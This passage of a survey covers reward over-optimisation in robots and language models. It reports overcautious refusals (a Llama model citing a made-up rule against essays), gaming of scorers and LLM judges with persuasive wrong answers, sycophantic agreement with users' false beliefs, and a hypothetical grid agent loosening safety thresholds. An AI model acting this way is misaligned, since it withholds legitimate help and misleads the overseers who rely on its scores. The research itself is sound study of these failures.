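If the gold scorer and the small scorer overrate the same reply, that reply counts as a success in the experiment. If a gold scorer had been trained on the robot hand's single camera view, for example, the gold score would have risen as the hand learned to hover in front of the ball. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may make correlated errors. The true reward may therefore peak earlier than the gold score and fall further. The curves are better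 evidence about how scorer size and data affect the loss than about how much optimisation is safe for people who use the model.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The bound of Aouad and colleagues assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. The size of rare errors matters just as much. The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

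*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy raises the total probability of all replies that score above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. These replies become rarer as $t$ grows, but each scores at least $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average.

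Suppose the original policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for $t$ above 1. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds 15 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 10,000 adds 150 points with a divergence of 0.003 nats. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% would add only 10 points and require a divergence of 9.9 nats.

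In both heavy-tailed cases, at least 99% of replies are the same as before. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such small divergences, so nearly all the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under a plain KL penalty.

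Light tails give the opposite result if the error is also independent of the true reward. The reweighting factor then splits into two parts,

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta},$$

so training favours high true rewards just as it would without any error (provided the tails are thin enough for these averages to be finite). Reducing $\beta$, which here is again the price of moving away, keeps raising the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy is critical. It decides whether over-optimisation is merely useless, which they call the weak form of the law, or harmful, which they call the strong form.

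Scores from real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies from a chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B, and the scores were roughly normal. Scores for random text were harder to interpret. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Their search covered only a tiny part of possible texts.

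If tails are light, independence would predict no decline, but Gao and colleagues measured one. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and true reward are not independent. They give a neat example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every level of true reward. Yet a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre reply with a large error than from a truly excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never gets the average true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour the top of the mediocre range, so it should be 1.)

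This example produces a plateau. A decline requires the largest errors to fall on bad outcomes, as in the four-outcome example, where success dropped to 5% even though no score exceeded 1. Light tails alone therefore do not make a scorer safe. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to give a formal account without assuming independence.

### How much information a safe scorer needs

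*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the limit of optimisation pressure, where an agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the highest-scoring policy. The objectives it studies are consequentialist, meaning that the reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the agent can bring about any given outcome with probability $a$. The designer doesn't know which outcomes are within reach, but the agent does, and it picks the one with the highest score. For the result to be safe with probability $v$, where $v$ is greater than $q$, the score must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

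$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $v = 0.9$, the bracket comes to 5.5 bits. If the agent can reach any given outcome in only one environment in a million, the score needs at least 5.5 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the score needs at least 5.5 million comparisons. The designer has to identify a safe outcome for each of very many possible situations.

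A policy chosen at random may be quite safe in this model, because it lacks the skill to do serious damage. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Random edits would rarely get past review. But a highly capable agent scored on the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages while making a catastrophic blackout more likely.

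Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, if one outcome reveals little about another. They relax this assumption by letting outcomes within a group share a reward, and the bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but to show this they assume that a group is as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, which seems doubtful for a group as broad as "the grid goes dark". If the agent could reach even one group in most situations, the factor $1/a$ would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

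They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any positive limit on the information, there is a scorer within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without any information. A developer would still have to find that level for a particular scorer.

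## Results with robots and game agents trained on visual scorers

Gao and colleagues had to use one model to check another. With simulated robots and games, the simulator records whether a task succeeded, such as whether a drawer is open or a nut is on its peg, and researchers can keep that record out of training. They can then see whether an agent trained on a visual scorer got better at its task, and what it did when it failed.

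### High scores without success

In Assemble-Nut, a task from the Meta-World simulator, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained an arm on this task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The model judged from the video and the task description whether the arm had succeeded. Over five training runs, the arm collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

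The model tended to classify attempts as successful too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut, and it also missed some real successes. These errors compound, because if lifting the nut earns a reward and fitting it sometimes earns nothing, training does not push the arm towards the harder step. Gumbsch and colleagues chose the example to motivate a remedy, so it shows that training can fail this completely, but not how often.

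*SOLE-R1* covers 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. The robots learned with DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns control from camera images and stored experience. Each robot started with random movements and no demonstrations, and its only reward was a scorer's estimate of its progress at every time step. Robots succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks with the paper's own scorer, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the scorer and 5 when Gemini was.

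On the other tasks, robots mostly exploited the general-purpose models, whereas the paper's own scorer mostly gave low scores. To tell these failures apart, the paper compares the highest progress estimate in each episode with the highest true reward, averaging both over episodes. This measure may overstate exploitation, because a single frame scored too high can give an episode a high maximum even if it adds little to the total reward.

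The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the scorers' errors by their main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Cannot tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relies on appearances that usually go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
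| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general-purpose models mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp. People made much the same mistake about OpenAI's robot hand in 2017. The SOLE-R1 model more often failed to detect progress, and robots trained on it might hover near an object or keep tapping a handle while the score stayed low.

The training data seem to explain much of this difference. Robots exploited the model much more when the researchers removed genuine failed attempts from its training videos, even though the data still included successful attempts played partly backwards. Removing general material on spatial relations and changes over time also increased exploitation. Removing the written reasoning that precedes each estimate made the scores flatter and noisier, so more robots failed to learn at all.

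The developers ran these tests on their own model, with three training runs per task in simulation and one on the real robot. The difference from the general-purpose models is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the exact percentages in the table are less reliable.

### Success and wrong choices that rise together

In the runs above, measuring success would have revealed the problem. But *CriticHack* reports a case in which the success rate rises while the robot also learns to do the wrong thing.

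A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure. A diffusion policy controls the robot. This is a network that produces short sequences of movements by starting with random numbers and gradually removing the noise. After learning from demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, and 14.1% were wrong-drawer failures.

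The researchers then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. The reward was Robometer's estimate, based on eight video frames, of the probability that the attempt had succeeded. Control runs used the same starting policy, cabinet and amount of training, but the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 5 points either way.

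| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second visual scorer | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both rates rose in every Robometer run. The rate of wrong-drawer failures was 9.2 points higher after training on Robometer than in the control runs. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result, and the difference over all eight pairs was 8.3 points. Since only the reward differed, it must have caused the difference.

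The rise in success also overstates the improvement. Success rose by 10.0 points over the eight Robometer runs, but about half of this gain came from attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points when the reward was true completion.

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because they scored far above average. Among the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. As the reweighting formula predicts, both replaced the many attempts that achieved little.

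In a second study, with another cabinet layout and another starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8, whereas training on true completion raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. Over five runs, 302 test attempts that had failed in other ways before training succeeded after it, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures turned into successes. This study is a less clean test because its starting policy had already trained on both Robometer and RoboReward-8B.

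Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. The researchers rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75 on average, while original failures that had opened the top drawer, which matched the new instruction, scored 0.60. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", both groups scored below 0.02.

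RoboReward-8B made the same error even though its developers had trained it on examples meant to prevent it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) noted in *RoboReward* that most recordings of real robots show successes, so they created failure examples by pairing a video with the instruction for a different or nearly identical task, or by cutting the video short. In the drawer study, RoboReward-8B still gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. According to *CriticHack*, Robometer's developers had already found that RoboReward overrates attempts on the wrong object and that training on its scores reinforces those attempts.

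On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy on held-out attempts and the eventual success of robots trained on it. But they compared scorers at very different stages of training and measured only success, which also rose in the drawer study. An accurate scorer probably helps a robot learn its task, but the correlation gives no information about which mistakes the robot also learns.

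In Robometer's own recipe, the reward at each step is −1 plus the predicted progress, and the episode ends when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-drawer failures also passed it sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Because every step lowers the return, an agent could earn a higher return by opening the wrong drawer than the right one.

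The effect carried over to a real robot arm. The researchers tested the simulation-trained policies on a physical copy of the cabinet, with 120 trials each for the starting policy, the Robometer policies and the completion policies. The starting policy had wrong-drawer failures in 8.3% of trials and succeeded in 10.8%. The Robometer policies had wrong-drawer failures in 24.2% and succeeded in 17.5%, while the completion policies had wrong-drawer failures in 10.0% and succeeded in 20.0%. Wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after Robometer training than after completion training, a difference that is uncertain by about 10 points either way but clearly above zero. The rise in success after Robometer training could be due to chance.

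### Three placements of two cubes

In the second task of *CriticHack*, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The researchers used these two tendencies to predict, before training, what would happen in three arrangements.

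| Position of the right cube | Colour of the wrong cube | Predicted effect on wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, with three Robometer runs in each arrangement. Training on true success removed the wrong stacks every time. The last arrangement is the earlier two-colour case, where Robometer on average favoured the right cube's position.

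Swapping two similar cubes thus determined whether a robot trained with the same scorer made the mistake in most attempts or never made it. The success rate reached 88% with the correct cube in the second position. A developer who tested only that arrangement would probably conclude that Robometer can distinguish the cubes, when it only favoured the position where the correct cube happened to be.

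### How well the reweighting formula fits

The researchers compared the formula with the drawer results by reweighting the starting policies' recorded attempts. They chose the optimisation pressure so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The formula therefore had to predict only how the outcomes would shift, not how much the reward would rise.

| Study and reward | Success: predicted, measured | Wrong-drawer failures: predicted, measured |
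|---|---|---|
| Main study, Robometer | +9.7, +10.0 | +7.2, +10.2 |
| Main study, true completion | +14.3, +14.5 | −2.5, +1.9 |
| Second study, Robometer | +4.1, +8.4 | +3.9, +3.8 |

The formula fitted two of the three success figures well, but its fit elsewhere was uneven. It fitted worse for a success classifier trained on the simulator's labels, where it predicted that the robot's success would rise by 33 points and the actual rise was 16. One likely reason is that training the whole network also produces new movements, which the formula leaves out.

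The formula is better suited to a more restricted experiment, in which the researchers left the diffusion network unchanged and trained only a small selector to pick one of 24 fixed noise patterns for it. They ran it on both tasks, with two scorers and two training algorithms. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

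Training the selector in five drawer runs raised Robometer's average score by between 0.31 and 0.49, compared with 0.14 when the whole network was trained. Wrong-drawer failures rose to between 75% and 88% of attempts, and success fell to between 6% and 9%, although in two runs the fall could be chance. Selectors trained on true completion succeeded in 56% to 91% of attempts. The whole-network and selector results resemble the four-outcome example under weak and strong optimisation pressure, respectively.

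The evidence comes from two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the hardware trials cover only the drawer task. Choosing a drawer that is already partly open may also be an unusually easy mistake to learn. The researchers could count wrong-drawer failures only because they had defined them in advance. They would have grouped any other mistake that training made more common with the remaining failures.

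### Bonuses that slow learning

Earlier work by Huang and colleagues added a similarity bonus to a game's own sparse reward. The agent received instructions one at a time from an expert's walkthrough, and the bonus depended on how closely its behaviour matched the current instruction. The agents were trained with PPO. One similarity scorer used only the current frame, and the other used the change over recent frames. For comparison, some agents received no instructions and a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

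| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent change | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and similarity, current frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and similarity, recent change | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents with expert instructions and a similarity bonus did worse than agents with no help. Adding the similarity bonus to a novelty bonus cancelled much or all of the gain from novelty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the differences were small. Agents collected bonuses all over the room, even for falling off ledges, and tended to repeat easy movements such as walking in one direction.

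Huang and colleagues tested false negatives and false positives separately by adding errors to perfect scorers. One scorer gave no bonus for a chosen share of the subgoals (false negatives). The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off bonus of 0.1 at a chosen share of the places on the map (false positives). Final scores fell more with the false positives.

The comparison is not quite even, because a map has many more places than subgoals. With 1,000 places and ten subgoals, a share of 10% means 100 false bonuses but only one missing bonus.

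They also give a theoretical argument that treats the bonus as an estimate of the reward still to come. If the scorer wrongly marks an instruction as fulfilled, this estimate is too high, because the agent must still go back and carry out the instruction before it reaches the goal. Earlier theory gives an upper bound on how far a policy guided by such estimates falls short of the best one. Overestimates can raise this bound, while underestimates leave it unchanged. A higher bound allows for a larger shortfall but does not show that one occurs.

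Results from 2026 support the warning about similarity scores. *CriticHack* also trained its selectors on LIV, a model that compares an image with a sentence. In four stacking runs, tested where the wrong cube was blue, LIV's score rose while success fell from 23–38% to 3–9%. Selectors trained on true success learned the task, and their LIV scores fell. On the drawer task, LIV's score clearly rose in four of six runs, but success did not clearly rise in any.

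The broader claim, that false positives do more harm than false negatives, is less well supported. The SOLE-R1 model seldom reported false successes, but robots trained on its scores still failed to reach 50% success on 16 of 40 tasks, mostly because the scores gave them too little to learn from. The difference may depend on whether the agent has other rewards. An agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that misses a bonus can still learn from the game's own rewards, but a robot whose only reward is the score learns nothing from a success that the scorer misses.

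The claim also depends on what counts as a false positive. Huang and colleagues count any positive reward for an unfulfilled instruction, including partial credit. In Lee and colleagues' three simulated tasks, robots learned faster from learned scorers that graded progress than from one that only judged success or failure. These robots started from demonstrations, which probably made it easier to get from partial to full success. Huang and colleagues concede that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore, and that their use of long tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate the damage from false positives.

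### A late decline in driving scores

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving model that plans a car's path from camera images. The reward was a formula, rather than a learned scorer, that compares the planned path with paths graded by human raters. The formula could still go wrong in ways similar to a learned scorer. Its standard version checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path can wander between those times, and it counts only the best match among up to three graded paths. For training, Lu and colleagues checked the position every second and averaged over the graded paths.

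The training algorithm compared 16 planned paths for each scene. When the paths covered eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as turning, braking and changing lanes, the score on 100 held-out driving sequences rose from about 7.7 to 8.2. When all the paths followed a single intended manoeuvre, the score reached a lower peak and then declined by the end of training.

Lu and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since 16 similar paths get nearly the same score, which leaves the algorithm little to compare. Overfitting to the training scenes could also contribute. Another planner in the study, Curious-VLA, gained 1.33 points on the full set of scenes, most of which it had trained on, but only 0.15 on the held-out ones. Even that small gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the held-out scores to choose which checkpoint to report.

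## Results with language models trained on reward models and judges

A language model, unlike a robot opening a drawer, can claim success in the output being scored. For example, a solution to a maths problem may contain a wrong sum and a confident remark that the sum is right, and both can affect the score. The typical false positive is therefore a wrong answer that is written persuasively.

Unlike the people who watched the robot hand, the scorer receives the entire reply. But it usually lacks the facts the reply is about, and checking a solution may require solving the problem again. No simulator records whether an open-ended reply did what the user wanted, so researchers either choose tasks with known answers, such as school maths, or use a stronger model as the gold scorer. The stronger model may share the training scorer's mistakes.

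### Length and agreement with the user

Confident wording was the earlier example of a trait that raters favour and a preference reward model then learns to reward. Length and agreement with the user are two others. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how training changes any measurable trait $g$ of the replies to a prompt. For the reweighted policy $\pi_\beta$ described earlier, the change in the trait's average is

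$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\ e^{\hat r/\beta}\right).$$

The trait becomes more common if, among the reference policy's replies, those with more of it tend to have larger weights.

For length, $g$ is the number of words. Suppose length and score are normally distributed across the replies to a prompt, with standard deviations of 80 words and 1 respectively, and a correlation of 0.3. Training at $\beta = 1$ then makes the average reply 24 words longer, and training at $\beta = 0.2$ makes it 120 words longer. These increases are the same whether long replies score higher because they contain more information or because raters mistake length for effort, so a rise in length is not enough to show exploitation.

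Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false belief. Here $g$ is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Under weak pressure, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. This is the earlier condition applied to two classes.

With a Bradley-Terry scorer fitted to unlimited comparisons, the average score of agreeing replies minus that of corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are tactful, and raters prefer these to a correction 60% of the time. The rest are crude, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is 0.09 below that of corrections because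 the crude ones score so badly. Very weak optimization pressure makes agreement slightly rarer. At $\beta = 1$, the effect of the tactful replies outweighs that of the crude ones, and the odds of agreement rise by 35%.

How much this changes behaviour depends on how sycophantic the model already is, and a model that is confident of the facts shows little sycophancy. The same 35% rise in odds would take a model that agreed 50% of the time to 57%, but one that agreed 1% of the time to only about 1.3%.

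Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

Researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They added a wrong suggestion from the user, or a challenge to the model's first answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

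They then split the prompts by whether agreement scored higher and applied best-of-$n$ sampling. As $n$ grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. A checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the model it started from.

The sampling result is partly expected, since picking high-scoring replies will generally pick more of whatever scores high. It does show that a gap measured on one model's replies can predict the direction of change for another's. The 30–40% figure is harder to interpret because the model was following system instructions to agree or to correct. Replies written without those instructions may be more tactful or vaguer.

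### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before grading an answer might be harder to mislead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that output a grade directly. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers, graded replies to a wide range of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were then trained on these grades.

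The non-reasoning judges learned to predict only the grade. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its grades. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, then had the gold judge grade the models' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

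With non-reasoning judges, the training score climbed to nearly 9 while the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern much like the one Gao and colleagues found. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but the gold score still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

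A developer could not have predicted this difference from the judges' test results. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out replies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Ends in decline |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 0.90 | Ends in decline |
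| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 0.85 | Ends in decline |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 0.86 | Ends in decline |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.86 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.89 | Keeps rising |

The rising gold score was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read the replies of a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. By about step 1,100, the model was refusing ordinary requests on invented grounds and adding text that praised the refusal. All 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. When one user asked for a short essay, the model refused by citing a made-up rule against essays. The gold judge treated the rule as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal the top grade.

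Distillation may therefore have passed on the gold judge's mistakes along with its standards. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge, and suggest that detailed supervision helps in general. But if the small judge shares more of the gold judge's mistakes, policies trained with it will get higher gold scores even when users get nothing useful. For this Llama model, the late rise in gold score seems to consist largely of false positives, though some of the earlier, slower rise may have been real improvement.

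Language models also tended to get higher gold scores when the judges they were trained against wrote longer reasoning. Over-optimisation was more severe with judges that wrote about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning than with those that wrote about 200, and neither group did as well as the judges that wrote nearly 1,000. The cause is ambiguous here too, because the judges with longer reasoning also had more of the gold judge's reasoning to imitate.

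The misleading replies also worked outside the experiment, on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which GPT-4.1 judges a model's replies against a baseline's. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, above several much stronger models, but only 39.1% on the harder prompts. Models trained from the other two starting points did not do as well.

In a smaller experiment, the judges compared pairs of replies instead of grading them one by one. A Llama model trained with a reasoning judge of this kind scored over 86% on both parts of Arena-Hard after the benchmark's correction for style features such as length and formatting. Without the correction, the model beat the baseline more than 95% of the time. Its replies restated the task with extra requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

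A less accurate judge can also train a better policy for reasons unrelated to deception. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions. The judge scored each reply on a list of criteria, using either a yes-or-no verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings agreed with the majority view of three stronger models less often than verdicts did, but the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies that all receive the same reward, and ratings produce fewer ties. Most of the differences were small, and the study did not measure exploitation, but it gives another reason not to choose a judge by its test accuracy alone.

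### A stronger judge or a wider lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge hard to exploit. Some think it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, in which case a judge that works today would fail once the policy catches up. Others think it depends on the judge's own quality, so a good judge may stay useful as the policy improves.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) favours the first view. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the judgements instead of people. The baseline in the paper's study of debate was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy quickly learned to exploit the judge, and it did so faster when the judge was weakened further. According to the paper, exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is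 weaker than the policy. But weakening the judge while keeping the same policy lowers both the judge's quality and its strength relative to the policy, so this comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) varied both the judge and the policy to separate their effects. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on school maths problems. A judge read the problem and the proposed solution, without the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and policy, with two to four runs each.

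Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, using answers from the policy before training. The judge's lead was the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The exploited share was the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 was the rate before training and 1 meant accepting every wrong answer.

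Wang chose two pairs of combinations for comparison before running the last experiments the pairs needed. If the lead determines how soon exploitation starts, it should start no sooner in the combination of each pair with the larger lead.

| Pair | Judge and policy | Judge's lead | AUC | Step when exploited share reaches 0.5 | Exploited share, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
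| 1 | 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.5B judge, 0.5B policy | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the combination with the larger lead was exploited sooner and more completely. Over all 12 combinations, a higher AUC went with a lower exploited share late in training (rank correlation −0.69). The exploited share's correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, which could be due to chance. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

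The two views lead to clearly different predictions when the judge stays the same and the policy improves. If the lead matters, the more capable policy should exploit the judge sooner. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the more capable policy took longer, 37 steps instead of 26. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, it was faster at the 0.5 threshold, 90 steps instead of 192, but at the 0.3 threshold the times were 45 and 49, too close to distinguish. These results don't settle which view is right, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy is not much of an improvement on a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

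Another problem is that a judge's AUC depends partly on the policy it scores. All four judges that Wang paired with both of these policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, presumably because a better policy's mistakes are harder to spot. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The measure of judge quality may therefore already include some of the effect that the first view attributes to the lead.

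The two studies also cover different situations. Wang's judges were at least as large as the policies in every combination but one, which paired a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. That combination gave no evidence that the judge's lead over the policy matters. However, the judge solved 58.5% of the test problems, close to the policy's 61%, and came from a different model family, so the result provides little evidence about the situation in the Gemini experiment. Judge quality could still be the main factor while the judge is ahead of the policy, and a large deficit could cause separate problems.

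In each of the three families tested, the larger judge was exploited less, although the difference was borderline for one of them. Size did not reliably predict exploitation across families, as judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with exploited shares of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Wang's link between test results and exploitation seems to conflict with the agreement figures of Liu and colleagues, but the two studies used different kinds of judge. Wang used ordinary chat models without further training, while Liu and colleagues used judges trained to match a particular grader. Fine-tuning can make a judge agree with the grader more often on typical answers without making it more reliable on the answers that a policy finds by optimisation. Wang limits the AUC result to judges without such training, partly because earlier work found that fine-tuned maths verifiers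 were more accurate but easy to exploit.

Maths problems have known answers, so Wang could also check whether the policies got better at the task. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination, even as the judges accepted more and more answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge accepted almost every answer. The curves therefore lack the initial gain that Gao and colleagues saw. When the reward was correctness itself, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were at least part of the reason for its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward.

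Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of 12 combinations. Checks on four of these showed that the rise came mostly from less random sampling rather than from learning. For instance, under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled answers became 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers barely improved.

Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One was correct except for the last addition. With the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, accepted and rejected wrong answers were about the same length (186 and 183 tokens), so answer length does not explain this exploitation.

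The models in this study are small, and the judges answered without reasoning first. In a sample of 300 accepted answers that the automatic correctness check had marked as errors, the check was wrong about 5.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, so independent replication is especially desirable.

### Three categories in multimodal training

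Models that answer questions about images can also make claims about what the images show. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* sorts the resulting exploitation into three categories, which can overlap:

- Decision hacking exploits lopsided rewards for a choice, for example by refusing harmless questions.
- Evidence hacking mentions visual details to earn credit without basing the answer on the image.
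- Reward-form hacking repeats a high-scoring template whatever the question.

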